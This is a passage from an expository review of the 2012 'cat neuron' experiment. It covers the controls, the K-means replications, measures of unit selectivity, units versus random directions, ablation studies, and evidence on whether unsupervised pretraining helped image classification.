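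Such clues can be strong. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), researchers trained neural networks to tell which of three large image collections a picture came from: YFCC, CC or DataComp, all meant to be broad and varied. The networks classified 84.7% of new images correctly, where guessing would get about 33%. Accuracy still reached 78% when only a final linear layer was trained on the collection labels, so features a network has learned for another purpose can contain much of this information. The comparison with 2012 is loose, because these networks were trained with labels to tell the collections apart, and no single unit in the YouTube network was.

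Several of the 2012 results bear on the problem. Image patches and first-layer units could also have detected an overall difference in colour or brightness, but they scored at least 7 points lower than the best unit. The optimised picture looked like a face rather than an artefact of photography. The body test avoids this flaw because its people and backgrounds came from the same benchmark, and the best unit still beat the best image patch by more than 8 points. However, pictures of pedestrians share a framing that random backgrounds lack, which could have helped distinguish the two sets.

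Le and colleagues do not report a direct check, which would have used distractors from the face collection, such as patches of background cut from the same photographs.

Another error could have made the measured accuracy of 81.7% somewhat too low. The distractors were random ImageNet photographs, many of which show people, and the paper does not mention removing those with faces. Whenever the unit responded to a face in the background of a distractor, the response was counted as a mistake.

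### Removing faces from the training data

In the most informative control, Le and colleagues ran a face detector over the YouTube frames, removed every frame in which it found a face, and trained the network again. The best unit's score on the face test fell from 81.7% to 72.5%, below the score of the best image patch. The drop amounts to about 3,400 more errors.

The original unit was 16.9 percentage points more accurate than always answering "no", and removing faces from the YouTube training frames eliminated more than half of that advantage. There is no obvious reason for such a large drop if the unit had been exploiting a difference between the two test collections, so a good part of what it had learned depended on having faces in its training data.

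The remaining 7.7 points are harder to interpret. The face detector will have missed some faces, particularly small, turned or partly hidden ones, so some probably remained in the training set. Features learned from other objects may also help to pick out a face, and the difference between collections may account for part of the remainder. Removing frames also made the training set smaller and took away hair, shoulders and clothing along with the faces. The team did not report how many frames it removed or train on an equally reduced set with the faces left in, so some of the drop may come from having less data.

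In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran a stricter version of this experiment with a network that learned from labels. They first screened ImageNet's 1.28 million training images with a face detector. Two people then separately checked the remaining images, and the team discarded any image in which either of them saw the face of a human or another primate, or a cartoon or artefact with a face. After the team also dropped categories with too few images left, about 663,000 images in 736 categories remained.

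Xu and colleagues trained AlexNet on these images and looked for channels (what the 2012 paper calls maps) that responded more to faces than to any of 204 kinds of object. Such channels still appeared, although they were less selective than those in a network trained on faces as well. The researchers argue that a network can build a representation of faces from features learned on other objects, and that training on faces then sharpens it. The 2012 scores fit that account. When the training images contained no detected faces, the best unit scored 5.5 points higher than with random weights, and including faces added another 9.2 points.

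### A repeat with K-means

Later in 2012, Coates, Karpathy and Ng at Stanford obtained a face unit with a much simpler method, described in *Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning*. They used no autoencoder and only 240 processor cores, compared with Google's 16,000.

The team used 57 million patches of 32 by 32 pixels, cut at random places and scales from greyscale thumbnails of 1.4 million YouTube videos. They cropped at random because people who make videos tend to put their subject in the middle of the picture, and a network trained on whole frames might benefit from this as if someone had prepared the images. Most objects in the patches were off-centre or cut off. The team estimated that well under 0.1% of the patches contained a well-framed face, which could still be tens of thousands of faces.

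The first step was a variant of K-means that approximates each patch x by a single template from a learned collection D, multiplied by a number:

minimise Σᵢ ‖D c⁽ⁱ⁾ − x⁽ⁱ⁾‖², with at most one non-zero entry in each c⁽ⁱ⁾

This is the extreme case of sparse coding, with only one active template per image. The second step grouped similar templates into pools. The program picked a template at random and added every template within a set distance of it. It then added every template close to one of those, and continued until there were no more to add or the two most different members were too far apart. A pool's activation was the highest activation among its members. The Google network had fixed pools instead.

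Coates and colleagues applied the two steps twice. In the first round, they learned 6,400 templates, each 8 by 8 pixels, and 128 pools. Applying the pools to the 16 small squares that make up a patch gave 16 × 128 = 2,048 numbers. In the second round, they learned 150,000 templates from those numbers and then pooled the templates. Learning the second set of templates took nearly all of the three days of computing.

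The researchers looked for face units using tens of thousands of labelled faces and several hundred thousand other images. They scored each unit by the area under its precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of images activating the unit above a threshold that are faces, and recall is the share of all faces that activate it above that threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision, and the area summarises this trade-off in one number.

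| Detector | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Best unit learned directly from 32×32 pixels | 64% |
| Linear classifier trained on labels | 77% |
| Best second-round pool | 80% |
| Best second-round template | 86% |

These figures are not comparable with the Google network's 81.7% because the two tests have different baselines. A detector that ignores its input scores 64.8% on the Google network's test, but here it scores only the share of faces in the test set, which was probably around a tenth.

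The linear classifier learned from half of the labelled images, so the comparison shows that a unit trained without labels can beat a simple detector trained with them. But a linear classifier amounts to one template applied to the pixels, and faces in many positions and sizes do not fit one template. A deep network trained on the same labels would have been a harder test.

K-means did poorly as a baseline for Le and colleagues because, when applied directly to pixels, it has no tolerance to shifts or changes of size. The weakest detector in the table used K-means this way. Even its 64% came from a smaller training set with more faces in it, where a few templates turned into rough pictures of a face. On the full set, the single-layer method learned only edges and arcs, and its best unit scored about 45%.

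Coates and colleagues concluded that almost any method would find such units if it learns selective filters, pools them and runs at a large enough scale. This is plausible, at least for faces, because two quite different algorithms succeeded. Faces were the most common object in the thumbnails and the only one Coates's group tested. The result also suggests that learning a face unit does not require the 2012 network's particular sparsity penalty, or even an autoencoder.

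### A closer copy and a larger network

The 2013 network that Coates and colleagues trained on graphics processors was much closer to the original, though somewhat larger, with 1.8 billion parameters. Its training images were the central squares of 10 million YouTube thumbnails.

Their test set had 13,152 faces and 48,000 ImageNet distractors. On these images, always answering "no" would score 78.5%, so the team reweighted the results to match the earlier test:

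accuracy = 0.353 × (share of faces accepted) + 0.647 × (share of distractors rejected)

A footnote says the earlier test had 37,000 distractors, although Le and colleagues give that as the total number of images. This looks like a wording error, not a calculation error, because always answering "no" would score 74.0% with 37,000 distractors, and the reported score for doing so is 64.7%.

| Best unit for | Le and colleagues, 2012 | Random weights, 2013 | 1.8 billion parameters | 11 billion parameters |
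|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 81.7% | 64.8% | 88.2% | 86.5% |
| Bodies | 76.7% | 64.8% | 80.2% | 74.5% |
| Cats | 74.8% | 64.8% | 73.0% | 69.4% |

The new face unit made about a third fewer errors than the original, while the cat unit was slightly worse. The gain for faces may come from the data as well as the network, because people often choose a thumbnail that shows what a video is about, and cropping to the centre favours whatever is there. The random network now scored barely more than always answering "no", which confirms that searching through many units adds very little to the score.

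The repeat was not fully independent. Ng co-wrote all three papers, and Coates and colleagues thank Quoc Le for help reproducing the original result. They also took their faces and distractors from the same two collections, so the doubt about differences between collections applies equally to the 88.2% and 81.7% figures. Still, the repeat shows that the face unit did not depend on a single training run or on Google's software.

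The team then trained a network with 11 billion parameters on the same images, using larger filters in the upper stages and 18 maps per stage instead of 8. Although there were more units to search, the best unit for each of the three kinds of object performed worse than in the smaller network. For cats, it was only 4.7 points better than always answering "no".

Coates and colleagues called this surprising. Changing the settings and adding nonlinear functions improved the scores only slightly. The training objective may be part of the reason, since it does not favour units that match named categories. Coates and colleagues suggested that networks of this size might need new training algorithms or new methods of analysis. New methods of analysis would help if the larger network did contain the information about cats but spread it over many units, because a search for the best single unit would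 miss it.

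## Deciding whether a single unit stands for a concept

The name "cat neuron" combines four claims: that the unit responds to cats, that it responds to little else, that it picks out cats better than other directions in its layer, and that the network uses it. A direction is a weighted combination of a layer's units:

v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + v₃h₃ + …

A single unit is the special case of a weighted combination of units in which only one weight is not zero. Saying that a unit stands for the concept of a cat can mean that it responds to every cat, that it responds only to cats, or that it affects what the network does. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. A unit could respond to every cat but also to every dog, or it could respond only to cats but have no effect on what the network does.

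Most research on these questions has used networks trained on labels, especially AlexNet, so it bears on the 2012 units only by analogy.

### Measures of selectivity that disagree

Le and colleagues scored each unit by its accuracy at its best threshold. Other researchers have used other measures, which is one reason they disagree about whether networks contain object detectors at all. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several measures on the same units of AlexNet, including these three:

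- Precision is the share of a unit's most activating images that belong to one class. Gale's team used the top 60 images. Earlier work had called a unit an object detector if its precision was above 75%.
- Class-conditional mean selectivity compares the unit's average activation on one class, μ_A, with its average on all other images, μ_other. It equals (μ_A − μ_other) / (μ_A + μ_other), which is 0 if the averages are equal and 1 if only the class activates the unit.
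- Localist selectivity requires every image of the class to activate the unit more than any other image does. This is the strict test for a grandmother cell.

A small invented example shows how far they can diverge. Suppose a test set contains 10 cats and 990 other images, and a unit responds as follows:

| Images | Activation |
|---|---|
| 4 cats | 10 |
| 4 cats | 5 |
| 2 cats | 0 |
| 40 other images | 6 |
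| 950 other images | 0 |

The four images that activate the unit most are all cats, so precision over the top four is 100%. The average activation is 6 for cats and 240/990, or about 0.24, for the rest, so mean selectivity is 5.76/6.24, or about 0.92. This is an excellent cat unit by either measure, but it is not localist, because 40 non-cat images activate it more strongly than six of the ten cats do. A threshold of 3 includes eight of the cats, but 40 of the 48 images above it are not cats.

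Choosing the threshold by accuracy, the measure used in 2012, would instead give a value between 6 and 10. The unit then misses six of the ten cats but classifies 99.4% of the images correctly, compared with 99.0% for always answering "no".

Gale and colleagues found the same pattern in AlexNet. Of 2,239 units they sampled from a late layer, 1,487 had a mean selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. No unit in any of the three layers they studied was localist. The closest one responded to 8% of the images of its class more strongly than to any other image.

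One unit looked like a detector for monarch butterflies. Monarchs made up 59 of the 60 images that activated it most, and its mean selectivity was 0.92. But those 59 were 5% of the 1,241 monarchs in the set, and another 72 monarchs did not activate the unit at all. Gale's team also found the activation threshold that best balanced catching monarchs and rejecting other images, and nearly all the images above it showed something else. The team concluded that networks of this kind do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

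Even a good detector would produce many false alarms by this count, though, because monarchs made up less than 0.2% of the 721,536 images. A detector that caught 95% of them and wrongly accepted 1% of everything else would produce about 1,200 hits and 7,200 false alarms. Gale and colleagues accept that the unit responds to features that are more common in monarchs than in other categories, and that how selective a unit must be to count as an "object detector" is a question of terminology. They set a high standard because localist units are possible. In earlier work, small networks that had learned to recall several words in sequence contained units that were perfectly selective for one letter or word.

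### What pictures can hide

Many readers find pictures more persuasive than scores. The 2012 paper included the two usual kinds of picture: the test images that activate a unit most and an image optimised to activate it.

The most activating images show only the top of a unit's range. Anyone looking at the monarch unit's top 60 images would call it a butterfly detector, although monarchs appear at every level of its activation, including zero. The top images also depend on the collection they come from. More than a third of the 2012 cat test set was cat faces. If a unit responded equally to cats and to fur hats, its top images would be nearly all cats because the test set contained few fur hats.

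*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that choosing images by a threshold introduces another bias. Strong activations are rare, so most images that pass a high threshold only just pass it. A small change in the threshold can replace many of the images and make the unit seem to stand for something else. The team derived this result mathematically and checked it on artificial two-dimensional data.

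Optimised images have the opposite weakness, because they need not resemble anything the network would encounter. In *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, Offert (2017) points out that maximising a unit's activation alone often produces meaningless noise. Researchers therefore add a term that favours natural-looking images, and part of what a viewer recognises in the image may come from that term. This objection does not apply to the 2012 face picture, because the search that Le and colleagues describe had no such term.

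Even when the method for generating images strongly favours natural-looking ones, the images generated for most hidden units do not show recognisable objects. Gale and colleagues used a separate network to generate 100 realistic images for each AlexNet unit and asked volunteers whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for 59% of the units in the output layer, where each unit stands for a class by design, but for only 4% of the units in the last convolutional layer. When the volunteers did agree on what the images for a unit in that convolutional layer had in common, their answer matched the object in the unit's most activating photograph only about a third of the time.

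The volunteers said the images generated for one of these units showed dogs, and the photograph that activated it most was of a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest average activation was "monitor". The unit may be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, or it may respond to something that the retriever and the monitors share, such as a dark, shiny surface.

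Whether two things are unrelated is often a matter of judgement. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) shows one unit that responds to horses and dogs, and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jet aircraft. The first could detect four-legged animals, and the second could detect smooth pale shapes. The same doubt arises with brain cells. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that the "Jennifer Aniston" cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the sitcom *Friends*. The cell might represent two concepts, or one concept that covers both actresses.

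Neither kind of picture reliably shows what a polysemantic unit responds to. Its top images may all show the subject that activates it most, and its optimised image may show one subject or an odd blend of several. One explanation for such units is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. But training may not always be the cause, since *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) points out that units in an untrained network may also be polysemantic.

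Researchers have tried to use pictures more rigorously by testing whether people can predict a unit's behaviour from them. In the standard test, a participant sees images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then chooses which of two new images activates it strongly. Guessing should give 50% accuracy.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this test. They replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about what it responds to. Participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, because they could rule out the option that resembled the weakly activating images. An earlier study had rated ResNet-50 easier to interpret, with a score of 83% against 80% for ViT-B/32. Measured from the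 new baselines, ViT-B/32 ranks higher, at 27 points above its baseline compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

### Units against other directions

Suppose a unit does respond mainly to cats. That would mean less if almost any mixture of the layer's units did the same.

There is a good theoretical reason to suspect that it might. Suppose a layer has two units, and a cat gives the activations (1, 0) while a car gives (0, 1). The layer can be rotated by 45 degrees, replacing the units with two directions:

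u₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2

u₂ = (h₂ − h₁)/√2

A cat now gives (0.71, −0.71) and a car gives (0.71, 0.71). The direction u₁ responds equally to both, so it looks like a meaningless mixture. The rotation loses no information, though, and the next layer can compute the same results if its weights change to match. Its weighted sums therefore give no reason to prefer the original units. The usual explanation for why units might still be special is that the network applies its curve f to each one separately.

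*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) tested whether single units are more meaningful than random directions in the space of activations. Using images the network had not trained on, the researchers found those that activated a given unit most and those with the highest value along a random direction. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a rounded lower stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. AlexNet gave the same kind of result with photographs. The paper concluded that the whole space of activations, rather than the individual units, holds most of the meaning.

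If they were right, researchers shouldn't read much into any single unit, because they could have interpreted a random direction just as convincingly. But the evidence was a few rows of images, which the team judged by eye. The team also looked only at the images with the highest values along each direction. Those images are likely to have similar activations, and so to look alike, even if the images along the rest of the direction are unrelated.

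Bau and colleagues replaced the judgement by eye with a score. They assembled a collection of images in which people had labelled the pixels belonging to each of more than 1,000 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each unit in a convolutional network, they marked the places in the images where its activation was in its top 0.5%. They then compared the marked area with the labelled area for each concept:

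IoU = (pixels in both areas) / (pixels in either area)

Network Dissection called a unit a detector for a concept if the intersection over union (IoU) was above 0.04, and counted how many different concepts had a detector in the layer.

The team applied this to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. They then rotated the layer at random and counted again. The count fell by 80%, whereas it should have stayed about the same if units were no better than random directions. Smaller rotations reduced it less. The rotations did not affect the network's accuracy, because the later layers could undo them.

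This is much stronger evidence than the rows of images, and it contradicts the claim that units and random directions are equivalent, at least for that layer. But the test for a detector is lenient. If the marked and labelled areas each cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of only 77 pixels is enough to reach an IoU of 0.04. Gale and colleagues examined three units from other networks that had the highest IoU scores for "bus", and none reached a precision of 75%. This criticism applies more to the word "detector" than to the experiment, because Bau's team used the same test before and after the rotation.

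Units can beat random directions without being the best directions. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) searched for better directions in an early layer with 256 units by running K-means on the layer's activations and treating the centre of each cluster as a direction. They scored the interpretability of each direction by how similar its five most activating images were to one another, using a measure of visual similarity that partly agrees with human judgements. The K-means directions scored higher than the units. The advantage was largest when the team compared images by colour and smallest when they compared them by category, so it is unclear how much this result applies to a unit for cats. The result also relies on top images again, and K-means may favour directions whose top images are alike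 because it groups similar activations.

The most striking evidence against single units standing for concepts comes from a network trained to recognise faces. *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* (Parde, Hill and colleagues, 2020) examined the 512 units of the network's top layer using 22,357 images of 3,531 people. Together, the units identified people almost perfectly. Every unit helped to tell people apart, and identity explained 69% of the variation in a unit's activation on average, but no unit stood for a particular person. Most units also varied slightly with the person's gender, and just over half with the angle of the face.

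Parde and colleagues then used principal components analysis to find the directions along which the layer's activations varied most. Information about identity was mainly in the first 150 or so directions, gender mainly in the next 50, and viewpoint mainly in those after that. The layer therefore kept these kinds of information fairly separate, but a search through single units would have shown only mixtures. Every image in this network is a face, so a unit for faces in general, like the one from 2012, would be useless there. The result shows that a search through units can miss how a layer organizes information, but it doesn't directly test units that respond to broad categories.

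These studies suggest that units are often better than random directions but often worse than directions that a researcher searches for. Choosing between units and other directions is partly a practical question. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025), which studies models that control robots, argues for using single units, noting that meaningful directions line up with units in many large models. A sparse autoencoder can find more directions, but it needs a lot of data, which is scarce in robotics, and its results vary with the dataset.

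Colin and colleagues studied six recent image networks using directions found by sparse autoencoders instead of single units, because single units are often polysemantic. Participants saw images showing what activated a direction, then clicked on the part of a new image where they expected it to respond. On a scale where 50 is chance, a network trained on labels scored 86, while four newer general-purpose networks of similar size scored between 71 and 80. A network's performance on other tasks did not predict its score. Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. When asked to describe what a direction represented, they were most confident about DINOv2, one of the networks whose directions they understood least.

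### Whether the network uses the unit

A unit might respond selectively to cats without affecting anything else. Researchers usually test for this by ablation, which means fixing the unit's activation at zero and measuring how much worse the network performs.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, ablated units in three networks, trained on handwritten digits, the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and ImageNet. They compared the damage from removing each unit with its class-conditional mean selectivity. If the networks relied mainly on selective units, removing those units should have done the most damage.

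Greater selectivity did not mean that removing a unit did more damage. For the digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095, and many highly selective units could be removed with little effect. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage than removing unselective ones. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others.

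Morcos and colleagues had other reasons to doubt that selective units are important. Batch normalization, a technique that rescales activations during training and usually improves accuracy, made units less selective. Removing units also harmed networks that had memorised random labels more than networks that had learned real patterns. The team suggested that highly selective units may harm performance, and that studying such units or their optimal inputs "may be misleading". They cited the 2012 paper as an example of work that highlights selective units.

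Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), three of whom had co-written *Network Dissection*, replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They removed one unit, which responded to beds, from an AlexNet trained to classify photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

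The earlier study could miss this because a drop of 23 points in one of 365 equally common classes lowers overall accuracy by only 23/365, or about 0.06 points. A unit that matters a great deal for one kind of scene therefore looks unimportant when accuracy is averaged over all classes.

The bed unit was not unusual. More than half the units in the same layer lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points when removed, and removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much removing it affected overall accuracy, though it was a much better guide to the largest drop in any single class.

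The largest of 365 drops will often be sizeable by chance, so these figures need a baseline. The team rotated the layer at random, set one of the rotated directions to zero, and rotated back. This reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class less than removing a unit did, though the difference in overall accuracy was tiny. The result is evidence that units are special, and it is independent of the *Network Dissection* scoring method because it relies on the network's own classifications rather than human labels for pixels.

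The two studies are compatible. Morcos and colleagues showed that selective units are not especially important for a network's overall accuracy, and the reply showed that many units are important for particular classes. Neither study found that a single unit represents a concept on its own. Without the bed unit, the network still recognised many bedrooms. Zhou and colleagues had to remove the ten units that mattered most to a class to lower its accuracy by more than 40 points on average, while removing units at random had almost no effect.

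Ablating single units can also miss information that the network uses. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives an example with two hidden dimensions. Neither matches a variable in the explanation being tested, so the explanation seems to fail. After a change of basis like the rotation above, each dimension equals one of the network's two inputs, and the explanation fits. A negative result for single units may therefore mean only that the network stores the variable along another direction.

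### The four questions and the 2012 units

Le and colleagues tested whether their units responded to faces, cats and bodies, and partly tested whether they responded to anything else. They did not compare the units with other directions in the top layer or test whether the network used those units.

The evidence that the units responded to their subjects is good. The trained network scored higher than the same network with random weights on all three tests, and the optimised pictures are consistent with those scores.

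The units were not localist, since even the best one made thousands of errors. If the distractors that caused the cat unit's false alarms were mostly dogs and foxes, "furry face" would be a better name for it. Le and colleagues do not report which distractors these were, or how the cat unit responded to human faces and the face unit to cats, although they had both sets of images. Mean selectivity would not have shown whether the unit stood for cats either, because it assumes that activations are never negative, and many of these were negative after contrast normalisation.

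The team chose each unit because it performed best in the whole top layer. The other baselines, such as image patches and K-means, were not combinations of top-layer units. To test the units against such combinations, the team could also have searched as many random directions in the layer as there were units, and trained a linear classifier on the whole layer. The classifier should do at least about as well as the best unit, because it could put all its weight on that unit. If it had done much better, that would have shown that information about cats was spread across many units.

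Szegedy and colleagues had access to the 2012 network but ran their random-direction test only on the digit network and AlexNet. They trained a car classifier on the 2012 network's top layer to study how tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier. Le and colleagues report no unit for cars.

There is some reason to expect that single units were special in the 2012 network, because its sparsity penalty adds up the activations of individual pooling units, so rotating the activations changes it. Two pooling units with activations of 5 and 0 give a penalty of 5. Spreading the same pattern evenly over both, at about 3.5 each, would give a penalty of about 7.1. The penalty therefore favoured aligning common patterns with single units, although not necessarily patterns that people have names for. However, Bau and colleagues found that networks trained without human labels, on tasks such as colouring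 greyscale photographs, had many units for textures but relatively few for objects.

The network trained on YouTube frames made almost no use of its top-layer units, including the cat unit. Each stage's decoder reconstructed its input from the filtering activations, and the last stage's normalised outputs did not feed into anything, so removing the cat unit would have left every reconstruction unchanged. Asking whether the network used a cat unit makes more sense for the version that the team later fine-tuned to classify ImageNet photographs, because its classifiers drew on the top layer. Removing a cat unit from that version and measuring its accuracy on cats would have tested this directly, but Le and colleagues report no such experiment.

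## Judging whether unsupervised pretraining was worth it

The version of the 2012 network that classified ImageNet photographs measures the value of pretraining much more directly than the cat unit does.

### The gain on ImageNet

Le and colleagues took a network that had already learned features without labels and added one classifier per ImageNet category on top of its highest layer. They trained the classifiers first and then fine-tuned the whole network. As a control, they trained the same network on the same labels from random weights. They ran this comparison on two versions of ImageNet, training on half of the images and measuring accuracy on the other half.

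| | 2009 version | 2011 version |
|---|---|---|
| Images | About 9 million | About 14 million |
| Categories | About 10,000 | About 22,000 |
| Best earlier result | 16.7% | 9.3% |
| Network without pretraining | 16.1% | 13.6% |
| Network with pretraining | 19.2% | 15.8% |

These accuracies look low, but guessing among 22,000 categories would be right less than 0.005% of the time.

The paper's abstract highlights the result on the 2011 version of ImageNet, where accuracy rose from 9.3% to 15.8%, a 70% relative improvement. It introduces the figure with the words "Starting with these learned features", which suggests that the features produced the improvement, but the control shows that pretraining contributed 2.2 of the 6.5 points gained, about a third. The other 4.3 points came from training a very large network on labels.

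On the 2009 version, the network without pretraining did slightly worse than the best earlier system, so the whole improvement over that system depended on pretraining. The share of the improvement credited to pretraining therefore varies with the strength of the earlier system. Comparing the same network with and without pretraining avoids this problem. Pretraining raised accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on the 2009 version and 2.2 on the 2011 version, so the network classified 19% and 16% more images correctly.

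Those gains are far too large to be due to chance in the selection of test images. With about 7 million test images, an accuracy of 15.8% has a standard error of roughly 0.014 percentage points. But the paper gives only one result for each condition, so we don't know how much results vary between training runs. The team also used a different random split from those in earlier work, which could matter for a shortfall of 0.6 points but matters little for a gain of 6.5.

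The experiment also gives little evidence about the value of pretraining on YouTube frames. For this test, Le and colleagues pretrained on both video frames and ImageNet images without their labels. Some of the benefit may have come from extra training on the same kind of photograph the network later had to classify.

Pretraining did help, then, and yet within a few years most researchers working on images had dropped it.

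### Simpler methods did as well

Doubts about sparse autoencoders began before the cat paper. Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, compared several ways of learning a single layer of features. They cut 6-by-6-pixel patches from photographs, whitened them, and learned 1,600 features with each method. They then computed every feature at every position in an image, summed each feature's activations within each quarter of the image, and trained a linear classifier on the resulting 6,400 numbers.

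One of the methods was K-means, which they used in two ways. In the "hard" version, only the cluster nearest to a patch has an activation of 1, and all others have 0. The "triangle" version gives graded activations:

fₖ = max(0, μ − zₖ)

Here zₖ is the patch's distance from the centre of cluster k, and μ is its average distance from all the centres. If the distances to three centres are 1, 2 and 6, the average is 3 and the activations are 2, 1 and 0. The hard version would give 1, 0 and 0. The test accuracies were:

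| Method | CIFAR-10 | NORB |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 73.4% | 96.9% |
| Sparse RBM | 72.4% | 96.2% |
| K-means, hard | 68.6% | 96.9% |
| K-means, triangle | 77.9% | 97.0% |
| K-means, triangle, 4,000 features | 79.6% | 97.2% |

The result in the last row was better than every published result on both benchmarks, including those of networks with several layers. K-means also has no sparsity target or weight decay to choose, while the autoencoder has both, and the team had to search for good values. A blog post on an early version of the paper, *NIPS 2010* (2010), called it "The Deep Learning Killer" in its headline.

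The table is weaker evidence than it appears that K-means learns better features. The two versions of K-means use the same clusters, yet their CIFAR-10 scores differ by 9.3 points, about twice the gap between the autoencoder and the better K-means version. So how a system computes activations from its features can matter more than how it learned them, and a different formula might have improved the autoencoder too. Spacing the patches two pixels apart instead of one also lowered scores by at least 3 points. Coates and colleagues concluded that such choices can be as important as the learning algorithm.

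K-means does not use labels either, so these results are evidence against the sparse autoencoder but not against learning from unlabelled data. They also do not rule out a benefit from depth. In *Selecting Receptive Fields in Deep Networks*, Ng and Coates later stacked several layers learned with simple unsupervised methods and reached 82.0% on CIFAR-10. On STL-10, a benchmark with few labels and many unlabelled images, they reached 60.1%, compared with 51.5% for the single-layer system.

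### Better supervised training

Networks that did well without pretraining weakened the case for it more. In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) replaced the usual S-shaped activation function with the rectified linear unit, which outputs zero whenever its total input is negative.

Deep networks are easier to train with rectified linear units than with sigmoid units. Because a sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25, backpropagation through four layers of sigmoid units shrinks the error signal at least 256-fold unless large weights make up for it. An active rectified unit has a slope of 1, so it does not shrink the signal. An inactive one blocks the signal, but training works as long as enough other units are active.

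Glorot and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers (two for NORB), with and without first pretraining them as denoising autoencoders. They compared rectified units with tanh units, whose curve resembles the sigmoid but runs from −1 to 1. The table gives the test errors. The character set contains distorted letters and digits, and this version of NORB shows toys against cluttered backgrounds.

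| Units | Pretraining | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Characters | NORB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | No | 1.57% | 52.62% | 36.46% | 19.29% |
| Tanh | Yes | 1.16% | 50.79% | 35.89% | 17.66% |
| Rectified | No | 1.43% | 50.86% | 32.64% | 16.40% |
| Rectified | Yes | 1.20% | 49.96% | 32.86% | 16.46% |

Pretraining helped the tanh networks on all four datasets. It made almost no difference to the rectified networks on the two largest datasets, characters and NORB, where even those without pretraining beat the pretrained tanh networks. Glorot and colleagues summarise the effect on rectified networks as "almost no improvement", which is a little strong, since pretraining still cut their errors on handwritten digits from 143 to 120.

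These results help explain why Erhan's group found that pretraining kept its advantage even with a practically endless supply of labelled digits. On NORB, pretraining also helped Glorot's tanh networks however many labels they had. For rectified networks, the gain was large with few labels, shrank as labels were added, and disappeared when every training image was labelled. A good part of pretraining's lasting benefit therefore probably came from compensating for units that were hard to train.

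Rectified units also produced sparse activations without an autoencoder. In the networks trained only on labels, an average of 68% to 83% of hidden activations were exactly zero. An L1 penalty contributed, but about half were zero even before training.

Another new method, dropout, reduced overfitting. For each training example, it randomly sets some units, often half, to zero, so that no unit can depend on particular others. Erhan's group had found that pretraining also reduced overfitting, so dropout offered some of the same benefit with less computation.

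*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper) describes AlexNet, which combined rectified units and dropout. The network had 60 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as Google's, and trained on two graphics processors in under a week. The team also enlarged the training set with shifted, mirrored and recoloured copies of the images (data augmentation).

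They tested a slightly deeper version on the 2009 ImageNet with about 10,000 categories, again using half of the images for training. It classified 32.6% of the test images correctly, compared with 19.2% for the pretrained Google network. The two networks differ in too many ways for this gap to measure the value of pretraining. For example, only AlexNet shares weights across positions. Still, the gain from pretraining was small by comparison. Pretraining raised the Google network's accuracy by 3.1 percentage points from 16.1%, while the deeper AlexNet scored 16.5 points above that same 16.1% without using any unlabelled images.

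Krizhevsky and colleagues left out unsupervised pretraining to simplify their experiments, but they expected that it would help, especially if networks grew faster than the supply of labelled images.

The supply of labels also grew quickly. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, Meta's report on a recent image network, write that Google researchers were training on 300 million labelled images by 2017. They also note that features learned from ImageNet's labels soon proved highly effective on other tasks. This weakened the case for unlabelled data even where labels were scarce, because someone with only a few hundred labelled medical scans, for example, could start from a network already trained on a million labelled photographs of other things.

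### Pretraining with few labels

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (2013) accepted that unsupervised pretraining was no longer necessary for the best results. But it reviewed a range of papers and argued that pretraining still helped both optimisation and performance on new data when combined with the newer techniques.

Paine, Khorrami and colleagues (2014), in *An Analysis of Unsupervised Pre-training in Light of Recent Advances*, tested when this was true. They pretrained a convolutional autoencoder with rectified units on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, then fine-tuned it on some or all of the labels. In one comparison, which also used slightly shifted copies of the images, the accuracies were:

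| Labels per class | Unlabelled images per label | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 47.0% | 55.5% |
| 500 | 10 | 64.8% | 68.4% |
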